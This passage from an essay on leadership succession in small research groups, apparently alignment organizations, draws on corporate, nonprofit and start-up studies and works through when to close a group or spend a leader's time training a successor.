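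Boards behave as if a succession plan costs them 4 percent of the company's assets, although Celentano and Mello found no sign that plans hurt profits. The two researchers conclude that the deterrents are mostly personal, such as unpaid effort and the risk of offending the current chief. The board of a small research group may also avoid the subject because the founder is a friend. A fixed term, like the eight years for the Navy's reactor director, makes the conversation easier because everyone knows when the next handover is due.

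It is less clear how fast a group should replace someone who leaves without warning. The Stanford article reports that companies did worse the longer they took to find a permanent successor. But Rivolta's *Worth the wait?* (2018) found that after unplanned departures, companies that took longer did better on average, though not if a rival had hired the chief executive away. A company with capable deputies can search for longer, which may explain part of the difference.

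### Founders who stay to help

Nonprofits resemble small research groups more than large companies do. In Stanford Social Innovation Review, Donald Yeh, Katie Smith Milway and Jari Tuomala describe a study by Bridgespan, a consultancy for nonprofits. The study combined tax records with a survey covering 202 organizations whose founder had stepped down. Boards had forced out 24 percent of the founders, 31 percent had left amicably and completely, and 45 percent had stayed on in a different role, such as adviser, fundraiser or board member.

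Bridgespan, which sells advice on succession, found that handovers were most successful when the successor came from inside the organization and the founder stayed to help. It judged success by revenue growth, whether the successor stayed, and the organizations' own ratings. But boards are more likely to keep founders who get along with their successors, and those handovers would probably have gone better even if the founder had left.

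In start-ups, by contrast, Ewens and Marx found that replacing a founder helped more when the founder left the company entirely. Their method also better accounts for the fact that boards choose which founders to replace. One explanation for the difference is that venture capitalists usually replace founders because they want change, while a nonprofit may need the founder to keep its donors.

A founder who stays can make the successor's job impossible. Faunalytics' *Why Did You Quit?*, a study of animal advocacy groups, quotes a former director whose organization's founder kept changing the strategy and asked staff to work on his personal projects. The board refused to discuss it. Blue Avocado's *Readers' Thoughts* describes a nonprofit with eight full-time staff that was still in transition after 18 months, with its founder still involved. The board had wrongly believed he had a succession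 plan.

Founders who stay on after stepping down seem to do best with a narrow job and some distance from the staff. When the founder of Right To Play, a children's charity, stepped down, a written agreement put his successor in charge of the staff and left the founder in charge of relations with funders. Staff still kept going to the founder while the two had offices side by side, so he eventually gave up his office.

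### Reasons not to prepare a successor

Preparing for a leader's departure takes time from research, and a small group has little to spare. A day a week for a deputy, an hour a week per person for notes, and backups for four lines of work would use about 10 percent of the budget of the group of eight, not counting the teachers' time. If the leader stays for ten years, the group will have given up at least a year's work for protection it never needed.

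Being easy to replace could also make a leader more cautious. In *Lame-Duck CEOs*, Gabarro, Gryglewicz and Xia raise the possibility that such chief executives think too little about the long term and avoid risk. A research leader might similarly choose safe projects that produce a paper every six months. Leaders may also avoid training a successor because it makes them easier to dismiss.

Another danger is that the successor will protect the founder's agenda from people who would improve it. Knowledge at Wharton's *What Happens to a Business When the Founder Leaves* describes a study of thousands of start-ups. Those whose founder had died were about 50 percent less likely to change course than similar ones whose founder had lived. The successors apparently lacked the founders' authority to abandon the original plans. A research group that continues the founder's plan out of loyalty could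 also deter outsiders, as some star scientists do. A funder can reduce this risk by telling the successor that she is free to drop the agenda.

Some research agendas are worth funding only while their originator leads them. Suppose a funder doubts a theory but thinks its originator has unusually good judgment and will notice if the theory fails. If she leaves, the funder loses its reason to pay, even if her deputy knows the theory equally well.

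### When to close the group

Closing a group is better than replacing its leader if the remaining people would do more valuable work elsewhere. Suppose four researchers remain, and together they would produce 4 units of work a year with one of them in charge. If each would produce 1.3 units at another alignment group, their total would be 5.2. Closing their group would then benefit the field, unless nobody else would pursue their agenda and it is valuable enough to make up the difference. A useful test is whether a funder who had never heard of the founder would start the group today with these four people.

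The decision is harder if the leader leaves because she has lost faith in the work. Jesse Clifton stepped down because he had come to think that nobody could tell whether efforts to reduce the risk of vast suffering did more good than harm. The rest of the center's conceptual research team had reached a similar view. The board and the other staff had not, and they kept the center open. Its later work on training models suggests that it still had a productive team, but doesn't settle Clifton's doubt about whether such efforts help in the long run.

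Closing a group also means its founder can't come back to it. Paul Christiano, who left the Alignment Research Center in 2024, is its executive director again, according to its staff page. Jacob Hilton, who ran it in his absence, is still there as a researcher. Christiano could return to a working group because Hilton and the others had continued without him.

If a group does close, it should use its reserves to close slowly, not spend them all looking for a new leader. With six months' notice, researchers can finish papers, publish their notes on failed attempts, find jobs and pass promising projects to other groups.

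### Whether to spend a tenth of the leader's time on a successor

In the earlier example of a group of five, the leader does as much work as three ordinary researchers. If she spent 10 percent of her time training a colleague to succeed her, the group would lose 0.3 researcher-years of work each year.

If she leaves without a successor, the group loses 3 researcher-years of work a year for two years while it finds and trains somebody, or 6 in total. A trained successor could do two-thirds of her work at once, and the group could soon hire someone for the successor's old job. It would then lose only 2, so training avoids a loss of 4. The group breaks even when

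chance of the leader leaving each year = yearly cost of training ÷ (chance the successor works out × loss avoided)

If the successor is certain to work out, this is 0.3 ÷ 4 = 7.5 percent. But the successor may also leave, or turn out to be unable to lead:

| Chance that the successor is still there and able to lead | Break-even chance of the leader leaving each year |
|---|---|
| 100% | 7.5% |
| 75% | 10% |
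| 50% | 15% |
| 25% | 30% |

At the 15 percent chance of leaving assumed earlier, training a successor is worthwhile only if that person is more likely than not to work out. It isn't worthwhile if the successor would probably leave at the same time.

Whether the training is worthwhile depends mainly on how much of the leader's work somebody else could learn to do, and also on whether the trainee benefits in the meantime. If the lessons add 0.1 researcher-years to the trainee's own output each year, the net loss falls to 0.2, and the break-even chance in the 50 percent row falls from 15 to 10 percent. The leader's own productivity does not affect the result. If she did the work of six people instead of three, the group would lose twice as much research for each hour she spent teaching, but also twice as much when she left.

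These figures assume that the successor is ready immediately. If training takes two years and the leader has a 60 percent chance of leaving each year, she has only a 16 percent chance (0.4 × 0.4) of staying to finish it. A leader who expects to leave that soon should spend much more than a tenth of her time on the handover, starting with her notes and introductions to funders.
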